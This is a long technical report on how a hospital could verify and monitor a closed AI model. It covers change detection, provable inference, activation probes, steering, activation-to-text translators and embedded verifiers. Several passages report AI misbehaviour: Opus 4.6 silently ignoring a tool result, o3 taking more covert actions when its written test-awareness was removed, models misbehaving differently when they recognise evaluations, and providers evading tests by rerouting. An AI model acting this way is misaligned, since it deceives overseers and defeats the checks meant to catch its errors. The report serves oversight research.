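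*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) detects changes to a model using only its output tokens. It looks for prompts on which the model gives two tokens nearly equal probability, because a slight change to the model then shifts its output towards one of them. The researchers found at least one such prompt for 53 of 93 endpoints and checked those 53 daily for 23 days, during which eight changed persistently. If changes continued at that rate, nearly three-quarters of the endpoints would change during a six-month validation like the hospital's. Hourly checks would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year. However, the researchers found no usable prompt for the other 40 endpoints, and they searched at a temperature of zero, which GPT-6 models don't accept when reasoning.

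### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof can verify which model produced a single reply, whereas a statistical test gives evidence about a batch of replies. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a provider could commit to a model and then prove that this model produced each response.

The commitment works like a digest, except that the provider can later prove facts about the weights without revealing them. Software rewrites the model's calculation as a very large set of equations in whole numbers. Checking them all would mean redoing the calculation, so the checker tests random weighted combinations of them. If one equation is false, a random combination will almost certainly fail. The random numbers come from hashing what the provider has already committed to, so the provider cannot choose errors that cancel out.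 A zero-knowledge proof also masks the intermediate values, so the checker learns nothing more about the weights.

Anthropic released a prototype, FlashProve, in November 2026 and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. The only earlier proof of that model's inference took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives most of the new figures. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) adds details of FlashProve and presents a rival system.

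| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Proving time on one graphics processor | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Size of proof | 19 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check on one processor core or thread | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
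| What the proof covers by default | One token | The whole reply, including sampling and stopping |

FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much processor time as running the model normally. The hospital handles only 300 letters a day, and at 1,024 tokens each, proving a day's letters would take one processor about 47 minutes. The added processor time would be far too much for a chatbot with millions of users.

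FlashProve proves one token by default, which can be enough for the hospital. The proof shows that the token is the model's most probable continuation of the text so far. If the model answers with a single label and no reasoning, that token is the whole answer. If it reasons first, the proof covers the label, given that reasoning, but does not check the reasoning.

The more serious difficulty is that both systems prove the output of a copy of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while providers normally serve models that use floating-point arithmetic. The most probable next token in FlashProve's copy differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable's copy of Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 13.7%. A provider could avoid the mismatch by serving the whole-number version to the hospital, which would then have to validate that version.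 Sable would still not suit a closed model, because its proofs would eventually leak the weights. Solberg estimates that this would take about 20,000 proofs. The hospital alone would request that many in 67 days.

Song proposes proving the floating-point calculation itself by checking random samples of it against a permitted rounding error. The provider's commitment covers the number format, hidden prompts and sampling rule as well as the weights. So far, the full proof has run on a model of only 0.6 billion parameters. At the default settings, it lets a provider replace just under half of the generated tokens. For example, a provider could let the model reason for 1,000 tokens, change the final label from "urgent" to "routine", and still pass the check. Tightening the limits to 10% would require 6.6 times as much computation and still permit that change. The first version covers separate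 filters only if the provider commits to them as models of their own.

### Version pinning and notice of changes

Tests and proofs reveal a change only after the provider has made it, but a contract can forbid changes for a time, or at least require the provider to warn the hospital beforehand. Under version pinning, the provider agrees that a model name will refer to one fixed version for a stated period. A pin that covers only the weights would still let the provider change the number format or add a filter, so the contract should name everything that can alter a label: weights, number format, hidden prompts, sampling rule, reasoning budget and filters.

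Notice is most useful if the old version stays available while the hospital tests the new one. The hospital can immediately run the new version on the thousands of letters the consultants have already judged, instead of waiting 100 days for another 30,000 to arrive. It should also add some recent letters in case the mix of letters has changed.

The provider still has to keep its promise, and the hospital has to be able to notice if it doesn't. Cheap daily tests give the hospital some evidence for a complaint, and the risk of being caught should deter the provider from substituting a very different model.

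### Changes that escape outside tests

Suppose an update changes the label on one letter in 1,000. A test of 200 letters has only an 18% chance of including an affected one. If the new labels are wrong, the update causes failures at ten times the rate of one in 10,000 that the hospital was trying to guarantee. Rerunning 30,000 stored letters would find about 30 changed labels. But if the model's answers vary between runs anyway, as a reasoning model's often do, those 30 could be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

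Even that would miss some changes. A backdoor triggered by a phrase that appears in none of the stored letters would change none of the 30,000 labels. A provider could also switch to a cheaper model for two busy hours between tests, or recognise the test prompts and send only those to the original model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses rerouting by using prompts that look like ordinary traffic, and the hospital can do the same by mixing old letters into the day's post. The hospital has no comparable defence against the backdoor. If it held the weights, it could detect the alteration by comparing digests, even if no letter contained the phrase.

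## Probing a model's internal states

Matching digests would show the hospital that its model hasn't changed, but not what the model computes when it processes a letter. The model's activations can reveal some of that computation. Researchers can study the activations by training a small classifier on them, altering them while the model runs, or translating them into English. A deployer could use any of these methods without holding the weights if the provider cooperated, but each method requires different access.

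### Fitting a probe

The small classifier is called a probe. Suppose the hospital wants a probe that detects urgent cases, to catch letters that the model wrongly labels "routine". It first collects letters that consultants judged urgent and letters they judged routine, as alike as possible in every other way. The provider runs each letter through the model and records the activations at one layer. These are a list of numbers for each token, so the software averages the lists or keeps only the last one to get a single list per letter.

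Pretend that each list has just two numbers, and that the urgent letters average (3, 1) and the routine ones (1, 2). Subtracting gives a direction, w = (2, −1), which points from routine towards urgent. The probe scores a new letter's activations h by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results:

score = w · h = 2h₁ − h₂

The average urgent letter scores 5 and the average routine letter scores 0, so the hospital might set its threshold at 2.5. A letter with activations (2.5, 1) scores 4, and the probe flags it whatever label the model gives. Researchers often use logistic regression to fit the direction, which also gives a probability:

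p(urgent) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

If b is −2.5, this letter's probability is 0.82.

The hospital then has to test the probe on new letters, because a perfect score on the training letters is no evidence that it works. Real activation lists have thousands of numbers, and when there are more numbers per letter than training letters, a direction that perfectly separates those letters almost always exists, even if their labels are random. The hospital should also set the threshold using letters it kept out of the fitting, based on how many false alarms its consultants have time to read.

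In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a probe much like this one for Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weight model with 28 layers and 3,584 activations per token at each layer. They used 400 short patient cases, 144 of which physicians judged to contain a hazard. At each layer, they fitted a probe on four-fifths of the cases and tested it on the rest, repeating this with a different fifth held out until they had tested every case. The probe at the best layer had an AUROC of 0.982. In its written answers, however, the model identified only 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%.

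### The 53-point gap

*The Open-Box Fallacy* gets its 53-point gap by subtracting the share of hazards caught by the written answers (45.1%) from the probe's AUROC (98.2%). These are different measures, because AUROC describes ranking across all thresholds, while the share of hazards caught is measured at one. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The best probe was right in 96% of cases and the written answers in 70%, based on the study's counts, which is a gap of 26 points.

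Some of the remaining gap comes from how the researchers scored answers. Their software searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice for staff to contact the patient's healthcare provider. Better software raised the measured share of hazards caught to 73%, which cut Basu and colleagues' own measure of the gap from 53 points to 25.

The probe also had an advantage over the model because it was trained on the physicians' labels, which counted privacy problems and missed prescriptions as hazards, while the model had only a short prompt. The mix of cases may have helped the probe too. A physician wrote 200 of them, including 132 hazards, and the other 200 were real patient messages with only 12 hazards. A classifier that could only tell which cases the physician wrote would be right 80% of the time and have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe did better, but it had already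 reached 0.964 at the first layer listed, before the model could have done much with the text. The study didn't compare the probe with a classifier trained on the words alone, so it is hard to say how much of the 0.982 reflects the model's computation.

The hospital could make the same mistake. If most of its urgent examples came from one surgery, its probe might learn to recognise that surgery's template rather than urgency.

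### Steering

Steering changes the activations while the model is running. The software adds a multiple of a chosen direction v at one or more layers, and the later layers continue from the altered numbers:

h′ = h + αv

α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses it. For the earlier letter with activations (2.5, 1), subtracting half of (2, −1) gives (1.5, 1.5), which scores 1.5 and falls below the threshold. To remove the direction entirely, the software subtracts 0.8 times (2, −1), which gives (0.9, 1.8) and a score of zero.

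If a direction in a model's activations controls its answer, adding that direction should change the answer. Basu and colleagues tested this by shifting Qwen's activations along the direction from their average on hazards it missed to their average on hazards it caught. They also tested Steerling-8B, which its developer designed to produce answers using 33,732 named medical concepts that researchers can strengthen or weaken.

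| Change to the model | Missed hazards fixed | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chosen direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, chosen direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Steerling, hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

At strength 1, the chosen direction did no better than a random one. At strength 10, it produced a net gain of 15 cases but left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at that strength. Their counts leave out the 256 harmless cases, so they don't show how many false alarms the steering added. In Steerling, switching the hazard concepts off fixed more misses than turning them up, which would be surprising if those concepts controlled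 the answer.

Other work found a similar gap between detecting a fault and fixing it. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes detected false statements by several models, but steering along the probes' directions corrected none of them. The paper attributes this to the directions accompanying the error without causing it. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) followed models through training. After 1,000 training steps, probes could read the property almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every model size, but steering along the same directions never became reliable. The paper therefore warns against citing a probe's accuracy as evidence that anyone can control the behaviour it detects.

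The hospital doesn't need that control. If the probe flags a letter that the model has labelled "routine", the hospital can send it to a consultant. Basu and colleagues suggest using probes this way, as independent monitors that prompt human review.

### Translating activations into text

A probe detects only the property that someone trained it to detect. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a more open-ended tool that Anthropic developed. It uses two altered copies of the model under study. One copy receives a list of activations and writes a description of it in English. The other sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate:

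error = ‖h − reconstruction(description(h))‖²

This formula does not require readable English, so the researchers first trained the copies on summaries of the text that produced each set of activations. The finished tools captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

In one case, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The translations suggested that it had worked out 491 before the tool replied and relied on that figure, and a separate method for tracing influences inside the model supported this. A hospital would want to know if its model disregarded a laboratory result in the same way without saying so.

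The translations also contain made-up details. One, produced from a text about Korean historical records, named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They could check claims about the text by reading it, but they had no such check for claims about the model's reasoning, which are the ones an auditor most wants.

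### The access each method needs

| Method | Access to activations | Other needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting or running a probe | Read | Labelled examples to fit it |
| Steering | Write, and usually read to find the direction | A way to change the model's run midway |
| Running a finished translator | Read | The translator |
| Training a translator | Read | Copies of the model to fine-tune |
| Editing written reasoning | None | Permission to change the reasoning text |

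A provider could do everything in this table on its own machines. For a probe, the hospital could send letters with the consultants' labels and get back only scores. Training a translator is hardest to arrange from outside, because both its parts begin as copies of the model. A finished translator for a closed model would reveal much about the model's weights, so the provider would probably insist on hosting it. Anthropic has released translators only for some open-weight models.

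Most customers of closed models have no access to the models' internal states. The forum post *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough* points out that these customers can examine outputs, tool calls and logs but generally have to trust the provider to monitor activations.

### When a model recognises a test

Activations are worth this trouble only if they contain information that the model's text leaves out. Much of the evidence concerns evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is probably in a test and may behave differently as a result. Some models state this suspicion in their reasoning, but researchers have also found signs of it in activations when the text doesn't mention it.

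Anthropic measured both kinds in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the card, breaks down the results by turn in the test conversations. Only the activations showed awareness in 6.5% of turns, only the text in 0.8%, and both in 0.3%. Another 9.4% were unclear, and the remaining 83.0% showed no awareness.

By these figures, suspicion appeared in the model's text in 1.1% of turns, but it was clear in the activations in only about a quarter of those. The internal method may therefore also miss much of the unstated awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the same problem with Opus 4.6 in a test that gave it a chance to blackmail an engineer. The translations showed awareness less often than the text did, partly because the researchers translated only 50 tokens from each long response. Even tokens next to the written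 suspicion had translations with no sign of it.

On ten of 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, the translations showed awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts. On seven of those ten, the model never stated it. The rate in internal coding sessions was 4% (two of 50), and both sessions were about designing evaluations. Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so the researchers checked the measure by rewriting prompts to be more realistic, which should lower it. It fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations they tried. They recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how often a model believes it is in a test, and the same caution applies to the 6.5% for Mythos Preview.

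None of these figures shows that the awareness made the models behave better. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes more direct evidence from work with OpenAI on o3, an older reasoning model. The researchers measured how often o3 took covert actions. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed o3's written speculation about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such speculation. The starting rates probably differ because only the first set of runs already contained speculation.

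A test that left o3's reasoning unedited could therefore have measured little more than half the rate found after the speculation was removed. The experiment didn't require access to activations, but it did require editing the model's reasoning before the model continued, which ordinary interfaces to closed models don't allow.

A related Anthropic experiment did require writing activations. Anthropic suppressed internal directions linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. This suggests that unstated awareness also affects behaviour. Such experiments need a comparison with random directions, though, because Basu and colleagues found that a random direction changed about as many answers as the chosen one at the same low strength.

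Written reasoning may become less useful as evidence. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. The trend isn't uniform, since Anthropic judged that the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 reflected well what the model went on to do, though it also found some concerning hints about evaluation awareness.

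Running the model on live letters gives the hospital some defence against evaluation awareness. The defence is weaker for rare and dangerous conditions, because staff have to write those letters themselves and the model might recognise them as artificial. The hospital has the most reason to ask for activations from those runs.

### Probes for deception

The hospital might want a probe that detects when an answer misrepresents what the model has computed. Fitting one requires examples of the model lying and examples of it being honest. An easy way to get lies is to instruct the model to lie, but a probe trained on those examples may learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie.

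The choice of examples can greatly affect a probe's accuracy. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, the best-equipped lie detectors fell from an AUROC of 0.99 to 0.67 on unfamiliar kinds of lie. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) tested a partial remedy, which adds a prompt about the property of interest to the text before the probe reads the activations. This improved several kinds of probe, most of all when training data were scarce or the test cases differed from the training cases. It requires extra computation for each answer but only reading access.

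Another problem is that when misleading answers are rare, most of a probe's flags can be false alarms. Suppose a probe catches 95% of misleading answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and that the model misleads in one letter in 1,000. In 1,000 letters, the probe would flag about ten honest letters and one misleading one. At 300 letters a day, the hospital's consultants could easily read the three or so it flagged, but a chatbot company with millions of conversations a day would have too many flags for people to read.

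The hospital would find it much harder to confirm the 95%. By the 3/n rule, the probe would have to catch every one of about 60 genuine examples of deception to support a claim that it misses fewer than 5%. The hospital probably has no such examples. It could use deception that researchers have induced, but then it would have to assume that the model's own deception produces similar internal states.

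Apollo Research considers activations a signal that is harder to suppress through training than outputs are. The 2025 essay *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* concedes that faking internal processes seems much harder than faking answers, but objects that people who make this argument hold behavioural tests to a strict standard and assume that internal methods would pass it. The fall to 0.67 supports the objection, because the detectors failed on unfamiliar lies even though no model was trying to fool them.

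### Whether a deployer should insist on internal evidence

Apollo Research, which tests leading models before release, wants outside evaluators to have access to activations by default wherever they can reasonably suspect evaluation awareness or deliberate underperformance. It also wants them to have versions of the model that providers have steered away from evaluation awareness, and the same access as a company's own testers. Its argument is about loss of control, but it also applies to governments that buy models for high-stakes work. Apollo concludes that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and affects every black-box test result.

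In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad and colleagues argue that internal evidence should not be the deciding condition for deployment. They compare a model to a surgeon. Hospitals rely on examinations, supervised practice, records of outcomes, liability and the power to withdraw a licence, and don't ask how a surgeon's brain reaches a decision. On this view, a model needs a defined use, independent checks, monitoring, somebody accountable, a route of appeal and a procedure for withdrawal. Strength in one cannot make up for the absence of another.

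The surgeon comparison works well for monitoring real outcomes, but less well for examinations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, as o3 seems to have done, the test overstates how safe it is. Monitoring the model in use can correct this error if somebody finds out what the outcomes were.

Konrad and colleagues partly accept this. They grant that examining a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect a deceptive objective, and that internal evidence is necessary where it is the only reliable signal. They then cite the 53-point gap to show that understanding a model is not enough to control it. Their abstract describes the gap as one between internal representations and "output correction", but Basu and colleagues calculated it from the model's ordinary answers, before any attempt to correct them. The steering results better support Konrad and colleagues'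 point.

Apollo Research also claims more than its evidence supports. Its clearest figures on behaviour come from the o3 experiment, which required editing the model's reasoning but no access to activations. The translations of Opus 4.6 showed awareness in no more than 5% of transcripts on six of the 16 evaluations. An evaluator might sensibly plan for awareness in every test as a precaution, but these results don't show that it occurs in every test.

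Apollo Research asks what a model might do in situations nobody has tested, while Konrad and colleagues ask whether to permit one use, so their positions conflict less than they seem to. Whether a deployer needs activations depends largely on whether people can check the model's work before it does harm. The hospital's consultants can read a random sample of the "routine" letters on the day they arrive, which would probably reveal more about missed cancers than any current probe. An army that lets a model take thousands of actions across its networks may have no equivalent check, and the model's written reasoning may not mention the action that matters. It therefore has a much stronger case for insisting on activations, although the provider could compute them without handing over the weights.

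## Training verifiers that read a model's internal states

A hospital that wants to use activations as a safeguard needs an embedded verifier, a small probe that runs alongside the model in routine use and scores every answer from the model's internal states. The earlier probe looked for urgency in a letter. A verifier that estimates whether the model's answer is wrong would probably be more useful, because the hospital could send doubtful answers to a consultant.

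### Training only the head

The simplest embedded verifier uses the earlier probe's formula, here called a head, to turn an activation vector h into the probability of a mistake:

p(wrong) = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

The hospital supplies the labels. Its consultants mark each past answer right (y = 0) or wrong (y = 1), and the trainer adjusts w and b until p matches y as closely as possible. With the usual loss, the gradients are simple:

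∂L/∂w = (p − y)h and ∂L/∂b = p − y

Suppose the head starts with w = (2, −1) and b = −2.5, and an answer has activations (2.5, 1). The head outputs a 0.82 chance of a mistake. A consultant finds the answer correct, so the gradient on w is 0.82 × (2.5, 1), or about (2.04, 0.82). One step of size 0.1 moves w to (1.80, −1.08) and b to −2.58, which lowers the chance of a mistake for the same answer to 0.70.

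A hospital with the activations could do this calculation on an ordinary computer. But the trained head needs activations from each new answer, so the hospital needs access to them for as long as it uses the verifier.

Training the head also requires examples of the model's mistakes. A model that gets 22% of letters wrong, as in the earlier example, makes about 2,200 mistakes in 10,000 answers, but one that gets 0.2% wrong makes only about 20, far too few to fit thousands of parameters reliably. A hospital with a very accurate model may have to add difficult letters to get enough mistakes.

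### Training the model as well

A trainer can also change the model so that its activations reveal mistakes more clearly. The usual method, LoRA, leaves each weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, called an adapter:

W′ = W + BA

An 8,192 × 8,192 matrix W has about 67 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 262,144. To train the adapters, the software backpropagates the gradient ∂L/∂h = (p − y)w through the layers, which requires the model's weights. Somebody must also store the adapters and load them whenever the verifier runs. A provider could do all this for the hospital, but it would have to do more than return activations.

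*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches by training verifiers to detect invented names, dates, citations and similar details in long answers from open-weight models. On Llama 3.1 8B, training only the head gave an AUROC of 0.85, and adding adapters raised it to 0.89. The unconstrained adapters also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 70.9% to 63.4%. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions brought that score back to 71.2% and kept the AUROC at 0.89.

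Even with the penalty, the adapted model differs from the one the hospital spent six months validating. The hospital would have to repeat the validation or use the adapted copy only to read the original model's answers. The second option requires another pass through a large model for every answer.

### How much data the hospital would need

Suppose the model produces 8,192 activation values per token at each layer, each value takes 2 bytes, and the hospital collects 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each.

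| Data | Size |
|---|---|
| One token at one layer | 16 KB |
| Last token of every answer, one layer | 164 MB |
| Every token of every answer, one layer | 82 GB |
| Every token of every answer, 80 layers | 6.6 TB |
| The finished head (8,193 parameters) | 16 KB |
| One live check | One number |

The hospital could store everything on a single cheap disk, except perhaps the 80-layer version. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), recommends saving activations to disk when a probe reads one layer, because this makes it much faster to try new designs. It contrasts this with Anthropic's approach in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which used every layer and regenerated the activations during training. Anthropic's approach requires running the model throughout training, so it suits a provider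 better than a customer.

Saving only the last token cuts the volume by a factor of 500 but makes the verifier depend on a single position. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that an ordinary typing error sharply changes the activations at the affected token, which can break a probe that reads only that position. The effect fades within a few tokens. A family doctor's typing errors could therefore mislead a verifier that reads the end of the letter, but should have less effect on one that reads the end of the model's answer. The hospital could also store the average activations over each answer, which takes the same 164 MB, but averaging can dilute a brief warning sign in a long text.

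### Detecting invented details

Obeso and colleagues' work is closest to what the hospital wants, because their verifiers are trained to detect mistakes rather than misuse. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web to label each detail as supported or unsupported, and the researchers trained the verifiers on about 25,000 answers labelled this way. A human checker agreed with only 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. In a test with planted errors, the labelling process found 81% of the errors but wrongly flagged 16% of the true details.

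On medical questions absent from the training data, the head for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.87. Semantic entropy, which samples ten continuations and measures how much their meanings differ, scored 0.60. When the researchers asked the models whether a sentence contained a made-up claim, the AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on short trivia answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Fine-tuning the models to answer that question barely helped. But these models are old and fairly small. A current model with web access, the kind of system that produced the training labels, would be a much stronger text-only verifier.

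The medical verifier caught 65% of invented details at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of true ones. At that rate, if false flags are independent, 88% of entirely correct answers containing 20 details will have at least one flag. A hospital that reviews whole answers should therefore set the threshold by counting flagged answers.

Obeso and colleagues also let the verifier stop a model before it finished answering difficult factual questions. For every 1,000 questions, Llama 3.3 70B's wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, but its correct answers also fell, from 212 to 96. They consider this impractical for users who expect a helpful reply. It may suit the hospital better, because a stopped answer can go to a consultant. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a further warning that a verifier with an AUROC of 0.94 can make a system less successful when it intervenes. The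 hospital should test both the alarm and what happens after it.

### Probes that AI companies use

AI companies have built embedded verifiers to detect people seeking help with weapons or cyberattacks. Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 and compared it with two text classifiers. They used about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to get past the safeguards, and set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe. It did better than the smaller text classifier and almost as well as the larger one, which was built from Claude Haiku 4.5.

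Averaging the probe's raw score with the Haiku classifier's gave the best result. It beat averaging the two text classifiers' scores, apparently because the probe's errors were less correlated with the text classifier's. Anthropic's full system runs a probe on every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a text classifier. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic, of every million exchanges, the probe escalated about 55,000 and the system flagged 500 for refusal.

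Kramár and colleagues trained probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on 3,175 short examples, then tested them on harder material, including prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts. The design they selected averages over ten-token windows and keeps the highest average, which cut the misses to 3%. A verifier for long patient histories would probably need a similar design.

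The paper compares the probes with Gemini models that read the prompts as text, using a weighted average of false alarms and missed attacks. It says one probe outperformed all the text classifiers, but in its main results that probe's error was 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under an earlier weighting that gave missed attacks a fifth of the weight, several probes did better. The choice between text and activations can therefore depend on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, which a hospital has to decide for itself. Sending about 8% of cases to Flash and leaving the rest to the probe gave a lower error than either alone, though the uncertainty was large.

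In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) report a much larger advantage for activations over text. They trained a small recurrent probe, with about 350,000 parameters, on over a million labelled passages. The probe reads one layer of Reflection AI's Beam model and keeps a running memory of the conversation. They set the probe and several text classifiers to flag about 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. The table compares the probe with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that read the same conversations as text.

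| Result | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Single harmful requests caught | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Single harmless requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |

The probe was much better at finding where the harm occurred, which matters to a system that has to stop an agent before its next action. It was only slightly better at deciding whether a whole session needed review. At a stricter false-alarm rate of about 1%, its lead over Kimi K3 on whole sessions grew to 80% against 65%. On single requests, all three text classifiers did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates.

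The comparison also favours the probe, because the text classifiers were prompted general-purpose models that had one attempt per passage. The probe's training labels came from a language model that read the text and worked through a longer series of questions. Alfano and colleagues accept that their probe can beat a single-call classifier and still not beat that longer process. In that respect, the probe approximates a text-only verifier while using less compute.

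### What activations add to the text

Basu and colleagues left open whether their clinical probe had learned anything beyond the words in each case. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared probes with text-only classifiers for harmful requests. On one set of prompts, probes on four models had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.73. On prompts written by other researchers, the probes fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, and the text-only classifier scored 0.64. The probes' advantage on the second set ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, so the first set overstated the value of activations.

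*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes the results of direct comparisons with black-box monitors as mixed. For example, probes matched or beat those monitors at detecting some kinds of dishonesty, but in another study, access to internals did not help an AI agent that audits models for misalignment.

The clearest advantage of activations is that a probe can read them with very little extra computation, because the model has already produced them. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation that a language model does. Alfano and colleagues tested a probe on a running service with 64 simultaneous users. It cut output by 4.8% when it shared a processor with the model and by 0.6% when it had its own.

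This saving matters a lot to a company with millions of conversations a day but little to a hospital with 300 letters. The hospital can afford to have a second language model check every answer, and perhaps a third. It should ask for activations only if they help catch mistakes that these models miss. Cunningham and colleagues' combined classifier suggests they might, although it was used to detect attacks rather than medical errors.

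### When the model changes

A head is fitted to one model's activations. It will not run on a new model with a different width. If the width is the same, it will still produce scores, but they may be meaningless.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two small open-weight models, then kept the probes fixed and updated the models in 12 ways. The study covered 2,520 combinations of model, probe and update. Storing the weights at lower precision lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with adapters did so in 43%, and fine-tuning a model already stored in 4 bits did so in 54%.

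AUROC can understate the damage. For probes that detected harmful requests, the median fall in AUROC was 0.024, but the median share of harmful requests caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by ten percentage points. Duan realigned the activations to repair the probes without new labels. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, but none involved an entirely new generation of model.

Thresholds may also need resetting. In the work on distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs, the original probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The same probes flagged 38% to 68% of these prompts on the distilled models. The hospital should therefore recheck its verifier after every update, using letters the consultants have already judged, and retrain it for a new model. If the provider won't supply activations from the new version before retiring the old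 one, the hospital will be without a working verifier for a time.

Smaller changes in the serving software matter less. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) varied batch size and numerical precision, and found that probe verdicts changed in 0.12% to 0.15% of cases when the generated tokens stayed the same. But rounding differences sometimes made the model write different text, which could also change the verdicts.

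### Four ways to get a verifier for a closed model

| Route | What the hospital provides | What it gets back | Available for leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider trains the verifier | Letters, answers and labels | A score for each answer | No known standard service |
| Interface exposes internals | Letters, and perhaps its own head | Activations or scores | No known standard service |
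| Training in a secure enclave | Protected letters and labels | A score for each answer | No known standard service |
| Open model reads the text | Letters and answers, on its own machines | Activations from the open model | Yes, without the provider's help |

If the provider trains the verifier, it can use any layer and even add adapters, and nothing about the model leaves its machines except the scores. But the hospital gives up control over the verifier's design and has to share patients' letters and a list of the model's mistakes. It also has to trust that the scores come from the verifier it was promised. It can test this by withholding some labelled letters, and later by mixing answers with known mistakes into the daily checks. Anthropic and Google already have systems for this, but they built them to enforce their own policies. Alfano and colleagues suggest future work on probes that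 users could adapt with a prompt.

An interface that returns activations gives the hospital the most freedom, since it can retrain its head whenever it likes and keep its labels private, but it also exposes more of the provider's model. The provider could instead accept the hospital's head and return only scores, but exact scores can still reveal the activations. Each exact score p gives one value of w · h + b, namely ln(p / (1 − p)). With a width of 8,192, a customer who ran 8,192 suitably different heads on the same text could solve for every activation at that position. To prevent this, the provider would have to round the scores or limit the number of heads.

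The software for such an interface largely exists. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that runs a user's own probes inside vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The user can choose whether generation continues or stops when a probe fails to respond in time. Goodfire, an interpretability company, added activation collection to serving software for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters.

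Training in an enclave could protect the hospital's labels from the provider and the weights from the hospital. But the hospital could not inspect activations freely, which would make a faulty verifier harder to diagnose. After training, either the model must keep running inside the enclave or the provider must run the finished head on the same model outside it.

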